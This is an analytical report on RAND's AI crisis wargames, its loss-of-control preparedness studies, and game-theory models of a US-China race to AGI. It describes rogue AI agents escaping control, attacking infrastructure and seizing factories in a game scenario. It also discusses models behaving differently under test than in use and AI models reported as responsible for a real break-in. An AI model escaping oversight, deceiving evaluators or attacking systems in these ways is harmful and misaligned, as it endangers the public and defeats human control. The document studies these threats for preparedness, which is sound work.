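Predd's later work gives human control a much more prominent place than the list of five did. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for humanity to benefit from AI: people must keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and the world must be stable enough for them to build a society where they can do so. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper for Fudan University, took its central argument to be that humanity must preserve its ability to direct its own future. The concern extends beyond a machine that refuses to shut down, since people could gradually hand over their decisions without any AI resisting them. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the paper, had described that kind of slow decline on RAND's 2024 panel.

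## Games and response studies on AI crises

Mitre and Predd wanted officials to write contingency plans for AGI. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI uses *Day After AGI games* to find out what such plans should contain. Players act as senior US officials responding to an AI crisis, and RAND studies what they argue about and what they find they lack. Other RAND researchers have used methods other than games to examine the response to a loss of control over AI.

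### The 1995 exercises

RAND's "The Day After ..." exercise format is much older than its work on AGI. RAND had already used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons when the Pentagon asked in 1995 for help with information warfare, which includes attacks on the networks that run power grids, pipelines and payments. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the resulting exercise, which RAND ran six times over five months. Players from national security agencies and the telecommunications and computer industries worked through a scenario set around 2000, in which Iran was at war with the United States and its allies and Saudi Arabia was under threat.

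The players widely agreed that the government should first decide who was in charge. They wanted one office to lead the response, and wanted it close to the president because so many agencies would be involved. They disagreed about whether to bring domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence closer together, although a network attack might come from inside or outside the country. They broadly agreed that shutting down a whole infrastructure would not work as a defense, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis.

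Molander and colleagues looked for a consensus on how serious the threat was but found none. The players' opinions shifted during the exercise, apparently toward greater concern, and the researchers said theirs had shifted the same way. Some of this was probably learning, since the subject was new to most policymakers. But spending time in an imaginary crisis might make almost any threat seem larger, which is a reason for caution about the AGI games too.

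### A two-hour meeting

RAND's case for games starts from the idea that nobody can write good policy for AGI very far ahead. Its effects could be enormous, but nobody knows what form they will take, so the government will probably make most of its policy in response to particular crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that a game is useful at this stage because it can show which factors matter in a problem before anyone understands the problem well enough to model it. ("Infinite Potential" is RAND's name for the system that runs the games.)

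A game lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. In the usual version, they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security advisor and leads the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

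In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or develops in an unexpected direction, and the players decide again. The facilitator then asks how their first decisions look in hindsight. Some groups also work backward to identify what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

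RAND sets the games only 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume the world is otherwise much as it is today. This makes the exercise more practical because players can't rely on a treaty or agency that doesn't exist yet.

Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario. They look for the issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities the players wanted, and the *playbooks*, or prepared plans, that somebody would need to write. They include points that the discussion only implied, so the findings depend partly on the analysts' interpretation, and RAND also wrote the scenario.

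By October 2025 RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on them. The total has since reached the hundreds of games. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* lists policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners among the people the games are for.

### Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

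RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025, with 50 players in all.

| Players | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
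| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

In the first turn, every group argued about who had launched the attack and whether China was involved. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act quickly to stop China from making moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could turn it against the country whose help it needed most.

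The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single data center to measures that would themselves do great damage. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far. They also wanted to better understand what the AI was trying to do, since they could not tell whether there was anything to negotiate about.

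Two groups discussed the public's role in the response, and neither reached agreement. Some players wanted something like civil defense, in which people might even destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover and make the crisis worse. Players in two games also raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into many ordinary products.

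Players lacked fairly basic capabilities. They wanted to turn off the most dangerous machines without turning off everything, but they did not know which machines were at risk or whether the government could arrange a shutdown with the companies that made and ran them. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors to identify infrastructure to protect. They wanted a team that could analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but many noted that private companies employed most of the people with the necessary skills. All the groups also wanted backup systems for essential services and a channel, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI with China.

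Some of these findings follow from how RAND wrote the scenario. If the designers hide the attacker's identity, players will ask for better ways to identify attackers, and if the AI has already spread everywhere, they will wish there had been more preparation. The conflict between the possible responses is more interesting because it gives a specific reason to invest in identifying attackers and suggests that officials should delay any step that would be disastrous if they had the wrong culprit.

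The number of groups that raised a point does not show how much it matters. All four groups made plans that depended on talking to companies and governments, but only one noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, so officials might not be able to reach them. One player can find a flaw that other groups miss, which is a good reason to run the same scenario more than once.

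Smith and colleagues mostly pool the results of the four games, so readers can't compare the third group, in which nine of the 12 players were junior analysts, with the fourth, in which everyone had government experience. That comparison would have provided some evidence of whether analysts are good stand-ins for officials.

RAND planned further runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or might have better-protected infrastructure. If those players made clearly better decisions than the first four groups, that would be stronger evidence for investing in those capabilities than a list of what players wished they had. RAND would still need to run enough games to separate the effect of the new capability from ordinary differences between groups, the problem that had limited its 2023 experiment with chatbots.

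### Two Moonshots

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no attack, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) was the first report RAND published on the games. It summarizes six runs, which would have had 60 to 96 players in total if each was the usual size.

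Players often recommended helping American companies through more capital and looser energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures assume that the government knows what is holding the companies back, which the players also debated.

The players disagreed mainly about which danger to put first. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. This is the conflict between two items on Mitre and Predd's list, wonder weapons and instability. Predd also helped write the report on the game, so the resemblance is not independent support for the list. However, neither turn of the scenario features a dangerous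 AI, so the players who worried about safety apparently brought that concern with them.

How fast the players wanted to act depended on what they thought AGI was. Some thought the first to reach it would gain a lasting advantage, so they favored an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures. Players who thought of AGI as just another good model had less reason to hurry. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether they had days or years, even if they agreed on every fact in the briefing.

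The players most lacked a way to check technical claims. They could not tell whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic or whether the American company had built AGI, and the company had an obvious reason to say that it had. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, have a framework for working with AI companies, and be able to assess quickly whether a lead in AGI would last. The first two seem achievable, but the third may not be, since strategists with months to think about it still disagree.

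Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions outside RAND in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which drew on the experience of people who had led 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, another exercise about the future of AI, over four years. They found that races were destabilizing and that the interests of companies and countries were hard to align, and they considered international cooperation crucial to reducing catastrophic risk. The agreement carries some weight because a different team designed these games, although games built around competition will tend to produce lessons about it.

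### Viral Uplift and the economic games

Two reports from 2026 are based on more games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games with a total of 119 players. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus created with the help of AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

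Players disagreed about whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, a sensible choice because it would help against any outbreak, natural or artificial. Settling the disagreement about AI's contribution requires experiments like those RAND and others have run with chatbots and agents, rather than a game.

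The other report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), concerns the economy rather than security. Sytsma and three colleagues published it on November 16. It covers 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026. If the games were the usual size, they had between 260 and 416 players in total, who came from government, business and civil society. In the two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society, players had to respond as advanced AI disrupted the economy so severely that public trust, economic stability and technical control might all break down.

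In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond." Jonathan Welburn described a similar worst case on RAND's 2024 panel.

The players had a good point about safety nets. In most states, American unemployment insurance lasts up to about six months, which suits someone between jobs but not someone whose occupation has disappeared. But "every tool" is a very broad claim, since Congress can also extend benefits or send people money, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whether that would be enough depends on how many people lose their jobs and how quickly. The games can't be used to estimate either, because the disruption was part of the scenario.

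AI also improved a great deal between the first and last of these games. Players who heard "advanced AI" in May 2026 probably imagined a more capable system than players did 13 months earlier. Separate results for the early and late games would show whether players' expectations had changed.

### Cabinet games in Europe

RAND Europe took the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded the company that made the model.

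The officials could pressure the company, but this meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it, and perhaps damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety limits and open weights, which anyone could download, so pressuring one company was no longer an option.

The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem when they could have been responding. No one had agreed in advance on how fast or how large the attacks had to be to count as an emergency. The officials had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. They disagreed over how widely to share intelligence about the threat, with options ranging from telling only a few trusted allies to including potential adversaries.

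These games are probably better evidence about real governments than Robot Insurgency, because every player was a senior official. They also involved a much more ordinary danger, so players could see that their government lacked a threshold, a technical team and a reliable source of information without having to believe in AGI or in a machine with its own aims.

### Response plans without a game

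RAND Europe had reached some of the same conclusions a year earlier by studying the problem directly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. This definition can cover an AI that never resists shutdown but causes harm that its overseers failed to prevent.

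They divided the response into detection, escalation and containment, and found weaknesses in all three:

- **Detection:** Developers do most of the testing, with limited checking by outsiders, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Experts also don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs.
- **Escalation:** AI companies' safety frameworks do not share a consistent approach, and there is no clear point at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
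- **Containment:** Ordinary cybersecurity is essential but may not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommended a shared definition of loss of control and shared criteria for detecting it, regular drills at AI companies, and protection for employees who report problems. They also asked governments to consider making companies report serious risks and incidents. The report calls for thresholds, and setting them would mean deciding how many false alarms to accept. If officials waited until they were certain that people had lost control, containment might already be impossible, but if they declared an emergency for every odd test result, companies would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

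In another 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer considered the last stage of a crisis, examining technical options for countering a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He was broadly pessimistic, because the existing tools might not work and the most drastic ones would seriously harm the societies that used them. He therefore wanted governments to plan and do research before they needed such tools. His conclusion agrees with the players in Robot Insurgency who thought the second turn came too late for an effective response. It also makes early detection more valuable, because an AI running in one data center is a much smaller problem than one running in thousands.

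The games and these studies reached similar findings, but not entirely independently. Vermeer co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, and Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both the 2025 loss-of-control study and the European games. The researchers may have found the same gaps because they already expected them. Still, the European officials worked through a different crisis, and outsiders can easily check whether a threshold is missing.

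The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has found the same gap in the United States. It notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. After receiving a report, officials would still have to decide who leads the response and what they are allowed to shut down.

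### What players can stand in for

The games are most useful on this question of authority. In the American games, the players held some of the highest offices in government, but they did not control the networks, robots or AI models and often could not see what was happening inside them. The 1995 players had asked who should lead the response. Thirty years later, naming a leader would solve only part of the problem, because the leader would still depend on companies for information and cooperation.

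The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 was a small real-world example, but OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, so officials did not have to wonder whether China had done it. If a developer failed to recognize its own model's work, or chose not to disclose it, officials would be in much the same position as the players in the game's first turn.

Games provide no evidence about how likely an AI crisis is. However many times RAND runs Robot Insurgency, agents will attack Los Angeles because the attack is in the script. Running more games therefore adds no evidence that the danger is real, and players who come out of a game more worried have not necessarily learned anything about the odds.

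The games are also limited as evidence of what most officials would think. Players in all four Robot Insurgency games said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. If only half of all possible groups would say this, four groups picked at random would all say it about 6 percent of the time, so the view is probably common among people like the players. But RAND did not pick the players at random. It invited people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its own experts recommended. Officials who think the risk is exaggerated are less likely to spend two hours on a game about it, although some of them would help respond to a real crisis.

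Even the right people might act differently in a real crisis. A player who recommends mobilizing against China does not have to explain it to Congress or send anyone to fight, so players could be bolder than they would be in office. A real principal would also have a staff, classified intelligence and perhaps several days to think, and might find a better option than any in the briefing. It is hard to guess which effect is larger. The president, who would make the decision, does not take part in the game.

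The format may also favor the wrong kind of crisis. Each two-hour game presents one acute emergency that gets worse in a second turn, which helps hold players' attention. In its July paper on the AI "pentathlon," RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may instead become "a persistent feature of the environment." A government would then have to decide which of many small incidents deserved attention, and keep doing so after officials had grown used to them. A single meeting of the Principals Committee can't test that, but a longer exercise with a dozen ambiguous reports, most of them harmless, could.

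## Strategic analysis of rivalry and cooperation with China

RAND advises the US government on how to stay ahead of China in AI, but it also warns that a race between the two countries could cause a catastrophe. Players in its Two Moonshots game disagreed about which danger to put first, as do the strategists who write for RAND. Most of these strategists want the United States to stay near the front and reach some understanding with China. They disagree mainly about whether moving faster makes a crisis more likely and whether the race has an end point.

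### Shared interests and their limits

Chase and Marcellino took up both aims in a RAND paper of August 2025, in which they sorted the incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation under each of Mitre and Predd's five problems. They thought AGI could raise the risk of war if the United States or China achieved it, but could also give both governments reasons to reduce that risk. They thought at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better off, but they did not expect it to happen by itself and wanted careful, deliberate diplomacy.

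The incentives to compete or cooperate vary from problem to problem. A wonder weapon is worth most to a country whose rival lacks one, so it is mainly a reason to compete. A terrorist with an engineered virus or an AI that escaped its developers could hurt both countries, so each government has a selfish reason to help the other prevent either.

Diplomats seem to have started with the easier subjects. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, by Hass and Chan, reports that before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury officials signaled that the leaders would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors." Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the resulting dialogue on AI safety among the summit's most important outcomes, but warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow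 through, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process."

Even cooperation on safety can help a rival catch up. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help train a model to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips, including Chinese companies under US export controls. The two governments can probably share warnings about terrorists more safely than methods for testing models.

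### The race as a game

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when the race between the United States and China has the same structure.

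In the basic model, two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it gets a benefit *A* while the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to develop AGI, while a careful country facing a fast one has a chance *x* of doing so, which is less than half.

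The last two columns below use invented values: *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3.

| Situation | Country's expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| It is careful while the other accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 35 |

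When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both accelerate and get 50, though they would get 60 if both stayed careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't last because each side gains by breaking it.

When *c* is 25, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. Restraint is then stable, but so is a race, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still prefers to accelerate. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

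(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

The left side is what a country gains in expected benefits by hurrying while its rival is careful. In the example it is 16.

The same payoffs determine how much trust restraint requires. Accelerating always adds 16 to a country's payoff, but it subtracts *c* only if the rival is holding back. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing so is more than 16 divided by *c*, which is 64 percent when *c* is 25. When *c* is 10, no amount of trust is enough. Governments that want restraint therefore need to agree that the danger is large and have some way of checking on each other, as Abraham and colleagues also concluded.

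They then let the countries play repeatedly, with AGI arriving at an unpredictable time and ending the game. Until it arrives, each country earns interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* the return when both are careful, and *F* the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to keep the pace it first chose, restraint is stable when

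*C* − *F* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*)

With the earlier values and *c* at 10, the last bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the per-round payoff from careful development has to be only about 0.7 higher than the payoff from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be 6 higher. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems far away, which is a reason to negotiate early.

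Careful development would not obviously pay more in the meantime, since companies often hurry for profit. Abraham and colleagues also considered a threat under which both countries stay careful unless one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this can work if two careful countries earn more than two fast ones and each can detect the other's cheating.

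Root's 2026 game produces gloomier results. Mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but each side's dominant choice is to sabotage the other. Adding wonder weapons, the chance of a preemptive strike, or repeated play makes the rivalry worse. The two RAND models differ on whether repetition helps, so repeated dealings between Washington and Beijing are not in themselves a reason for optimism. More importantly, cooperation became possible in Root's game, as in the other model, once he added accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment, which play much the same role as *c*.

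Neither game can show how large that danger is, and the United States and China might judge it differently. Abraham and colleagues also assumed that one country racing is as dangerous as two, so in their model a country whose rival is racing gains no safety by holding back. If a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, restraint would make sense in more cases than the model suggests. They list this assumption among those that future work could change.

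### Five views of an AGI race

The papers RAND and Perry World House commissioned for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* do not share a position. The editors expected the race to intensify, and the contributors mostly argued about which part of it is dangerous.

| Contributor | View of the race | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | The danger is a long period of uncertainty, so a faster race could be safer | Let rivals observe one another's progress |
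| Miles Brundage | Speed is itself dangerous because developers cut corners | Standards, verification and incentives to take part |
| James Fearon | AGI won't let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival | Mass-casualty weapons in the hands of small groups, and mass subversion |
| Karl Mueller | Leaders may attack because of what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong | Make attacks on AI projects fail, cost too much or seem unnecessary |
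| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Ordinary arms control won't work, but rivalry can motivate other kinds of governance | A "cartel" of states and companies that sets standards for military AI |

Kreps compared the approach to AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went from crisis to crisis. She thought that a shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for mistakes, and that AGI could help leaders simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret their actions.

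Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see test results, the scale of training or similar signs of progress. She admitted that transparency raises a prisoner's dilemma of its own, because a country that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't. A fierce race would probably make governments more secretive, so it might shorten the uncertain period but make rivals' progress harder to judge. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and there is less reason to hurry.

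Brundage has better evidence. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold a finished model for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave little time to negotiate. He also feared a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides escalate before anyone can intervene, much as they did in RAND's 2020 wargame.

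Fearon and Mueller can both be right. Fearon argued that an attacker could never fully test a disarming strike, and that the defender could use decoys, keep vital systems off networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. But leaders might still attack an AI laboratory if they believed their rival was about to overcome these obstacles. Mueller added that threats of retaliation work poorly against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it.

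Vaynman and Volpe explained why AI arms control is difficult. Civilian and military AI can be almost identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. The cartel they proposed would use watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols to make military AI recognizable, and companies would join to keep selling to governments. This might help control weapons, but it would do less to prevent a commercial model from escaping or helping someone make a pathogen.

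### Who might control AGI

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight long-run scenarios for the AGI race, including "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s." It examines whether the United States would do better if a few actors or many developed and owned AGI. The scenarios cover more than which country develops AGI first, because that country could still lose power to its own companies or to everyone who obtained the technology later.

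In "The Corked Bottle," as RAND described it in a newsletter, a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. In terms of the game, the accident convinces everyone that *c* is large. This is a plausible way for rivals to start cooperating, but a bad one to count on, because the first accident might be too big to recover from or too ambiguous for the two governments to draw the same lesson.

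### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a plan for deterrence by sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks on training and escalate to strikes on data centers.

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and a colleague replied that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, and saw no clear threshold for a strike. Each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

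They also argued that the threat might not deter anyone. A country loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or suffers a successful attack, so it might as well continue and hope to keep it. This is a good argument if the country can only stop or carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that a government could aim its threats at especially dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A rival could then keep a slower program and avoid the attack.

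Hendrycks and Khoja also thought that RAND was blaming their plan for dangers that come from the race itself. They argued that governments will be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project with or without a written doctrine, so agreed warnings and gradual steps would be safer than improvisation. On thresholds, they pointed out that the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken the grid down.

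They are right that the temptation would exist anyway. But progress in a laboratory is much harder to notice than a blackout, and gradual escalation helps only if the target knows who is attacking it and why, while sabotage is least risky for the attacker when nobody can trace it.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney broke deterrence into three steps, assuming that the United States leads. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, China must act on that fear, and the United States must back down. He guessed that the steps had chances of 70, 60 and 60 percent, which gives about a 25 percent chance of all three happening. These are one person's judgments, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

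Delaney also noted that mutual sabotage requires rivals to be able to see into AI projects and disrupt them, so people who want it to work should not protect laboratories at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. RAND's work on protecting model weights therefore works against the sabotage plan. It also makes Mazarr's own proposal harder, because a rival will have trouble checking the intentions of a laboratory that spies can't enter.

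Mazarr proposed instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on AI elsewhere, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and make its society much more resilient. He argued that the nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so a doctrine of striking first reverses that logic.

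Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with many separate incidents and no single moment when one country can dominate. The AI break-ins of 2026 fit the assumption of separate incidents, but they provide little evidence about sudden jumps in ability. Mazarr conceded that leaders might think differently if a single profound threshold appeared. A promise not to attack would be least reliable in that situation, which is also when it would matter most.

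### Chips and verification

Export controls on advanced chips are mainly meant to keep the United States ahead of China. They could also improve safety if the United States used its lead to test models more carefully. In game-theory terms, a country that is far ahead gains little by hurrying, because it will probably be first anyway. The safety benefit disappears if American companies use the extra time to go faster. The controls may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to dominate China.

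Chip controls can delay a rival, but probably not for very long. If the computing power a model needs keeps halving about every eight months as techniques improve, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would reach the same performance about 27 months later, or sooner if it kept adding chips. Chinese companies have also gotten around American controls by flying suitcases full of hard drives to other countries, according to a report that Brundage cited.

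The same chips could help governments verify an agreement. Brundage argued this in the Perry World House collection, developing an idea raised at RAND's 2017 workshops. The most advanced chips depend on a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centers also take up land and use a lot of electricity, so countries can already estimate roughly how much computing power their rivals have.

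Knowing where the chips are isn't enough, because a company may control a data center in another country, and outsiders can't tell whether a cluster is training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. Better techniques also let a developer do more with the same hardware. Brundage hoped that special hardware could confirm that a system still had certain properties without revealing the rest of it, and that auditors could inspect the software. In the meantime, governments could warn each other before major releases, arrange visits to laboratories and do joint safety research.

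Imperfect verification can still be useful. In the game with *c* at 25, a country needed to be 64 percent confident that its rival was holding back for restraint to be attractive. Suppose it starts out 50 percent confident and carries out an inspection that would catch a cheater 80 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If the inspectors find nothing, its confidence should rise to about 83 percent, which is enough. But if leaders think the danger is small, as in the example with *c* at 10, even a perfect inspection won't make restraint attractive.

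Export controls on chips can interfere with efforts to monitor them, because the controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Brundage warned that two separate chains would be harder to track and could weaken both sides' reasons to negotiate. He thought monitoring could still work as long as advanced chip factories remained expensive enough to be hard to hide.

### The case for endurance

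Some RAND authors doubt that reaching AGI first is the right goal. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that Washington is preparing for a sprint when the real contest is a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Jackson made the same comparison in July 2026 and added the damage accidents can do. RAND colleagues had divided the competition into five races: to develop AGI, to use AI in the economy, to lead the global market for AI, to use it for military power, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. Jackson thought resilience could help a country in all five.

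Jackson started from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents," which happen in complicated, tightly connected systems however good the safety devices are. AI agents act quickly and often work inside such systems. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, only one in five said it had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. He therefore expected frequent accidents, most of them well short of a global catastrophe, and argued that countries should aim for the greatest benefit after subtracting the damage.

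The slower country could still win, as in this invented example. Suppose the first country gets advanced AI two years before the second and gains 100 units a year from it, but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse. The second also gains 100 a year once it starts, but loses only 20. The first is 120 units ahead when the second starts, but the gap shrinks by 20 units a year, so the second draws level after six years and leads from then on.

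The argument is persuasive as long as the benefits arrive steadily. If the early lead lets the first country improve its AI faster and faster, the second may never catch up. If the first country's AI escapes, the second could suffer as much as the first. Jackson was writing about futures between great abundance and extinction, so his case for endurance applies best to those futures.

The rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller also relies on resilience. It would keep later choices open, and it doesn't require trusting China. But resilience requires money and political attention, and a government that believes the race will end in two years has little reason to commit them to a long competition.

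### The charge that one aim always wins

Jeff Alstott's motto, "beat China and don't die," puts competition before survival, as critics might note. The physicist Tegmark has criticized a strategy that he says RAND and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, call the "entente," in which the United States and its allies would try to reach powerful AI first. Winning that race would not benefit the winner if nobody could control the AI it built.

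Critics have some grounds for thinking that RAND's strategists put competition first when the aims conflict. Mazarr's plan includes continued investment in AI, and Jackson recommends resilience partly because it could help a country outperform its rivals. In the game, a country gives up the faster pace only if it expects its rival to do the same. These proposals allow for a mutual slowdown, but none includes a unilateral slowdown by the United States.

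The game also supports RAND's best reply. With *c* at 10, a country whose rival accelerates gets 34 if it holds back and 50 if it accelerates too, and the danger is the same either way. But this rests on the doubtful assumption that a second racer adds no risk. If the United States has the most advanced models, it might reduce the danger considerably by slowing down alone, at least until China caught up.

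Other critics make the opposite complaint, that worrying about safety lets China take the lead. This is a reasonable objection to a one-sided pause or to an agreement that nobody can verify. It is a much weaker objection to hardening networks, improving security for models and preparing for accidents, which would help the United States whether or not China cooperated. These measures take some money and talent away from development, but they make an American lead harder to steal or disrupt.

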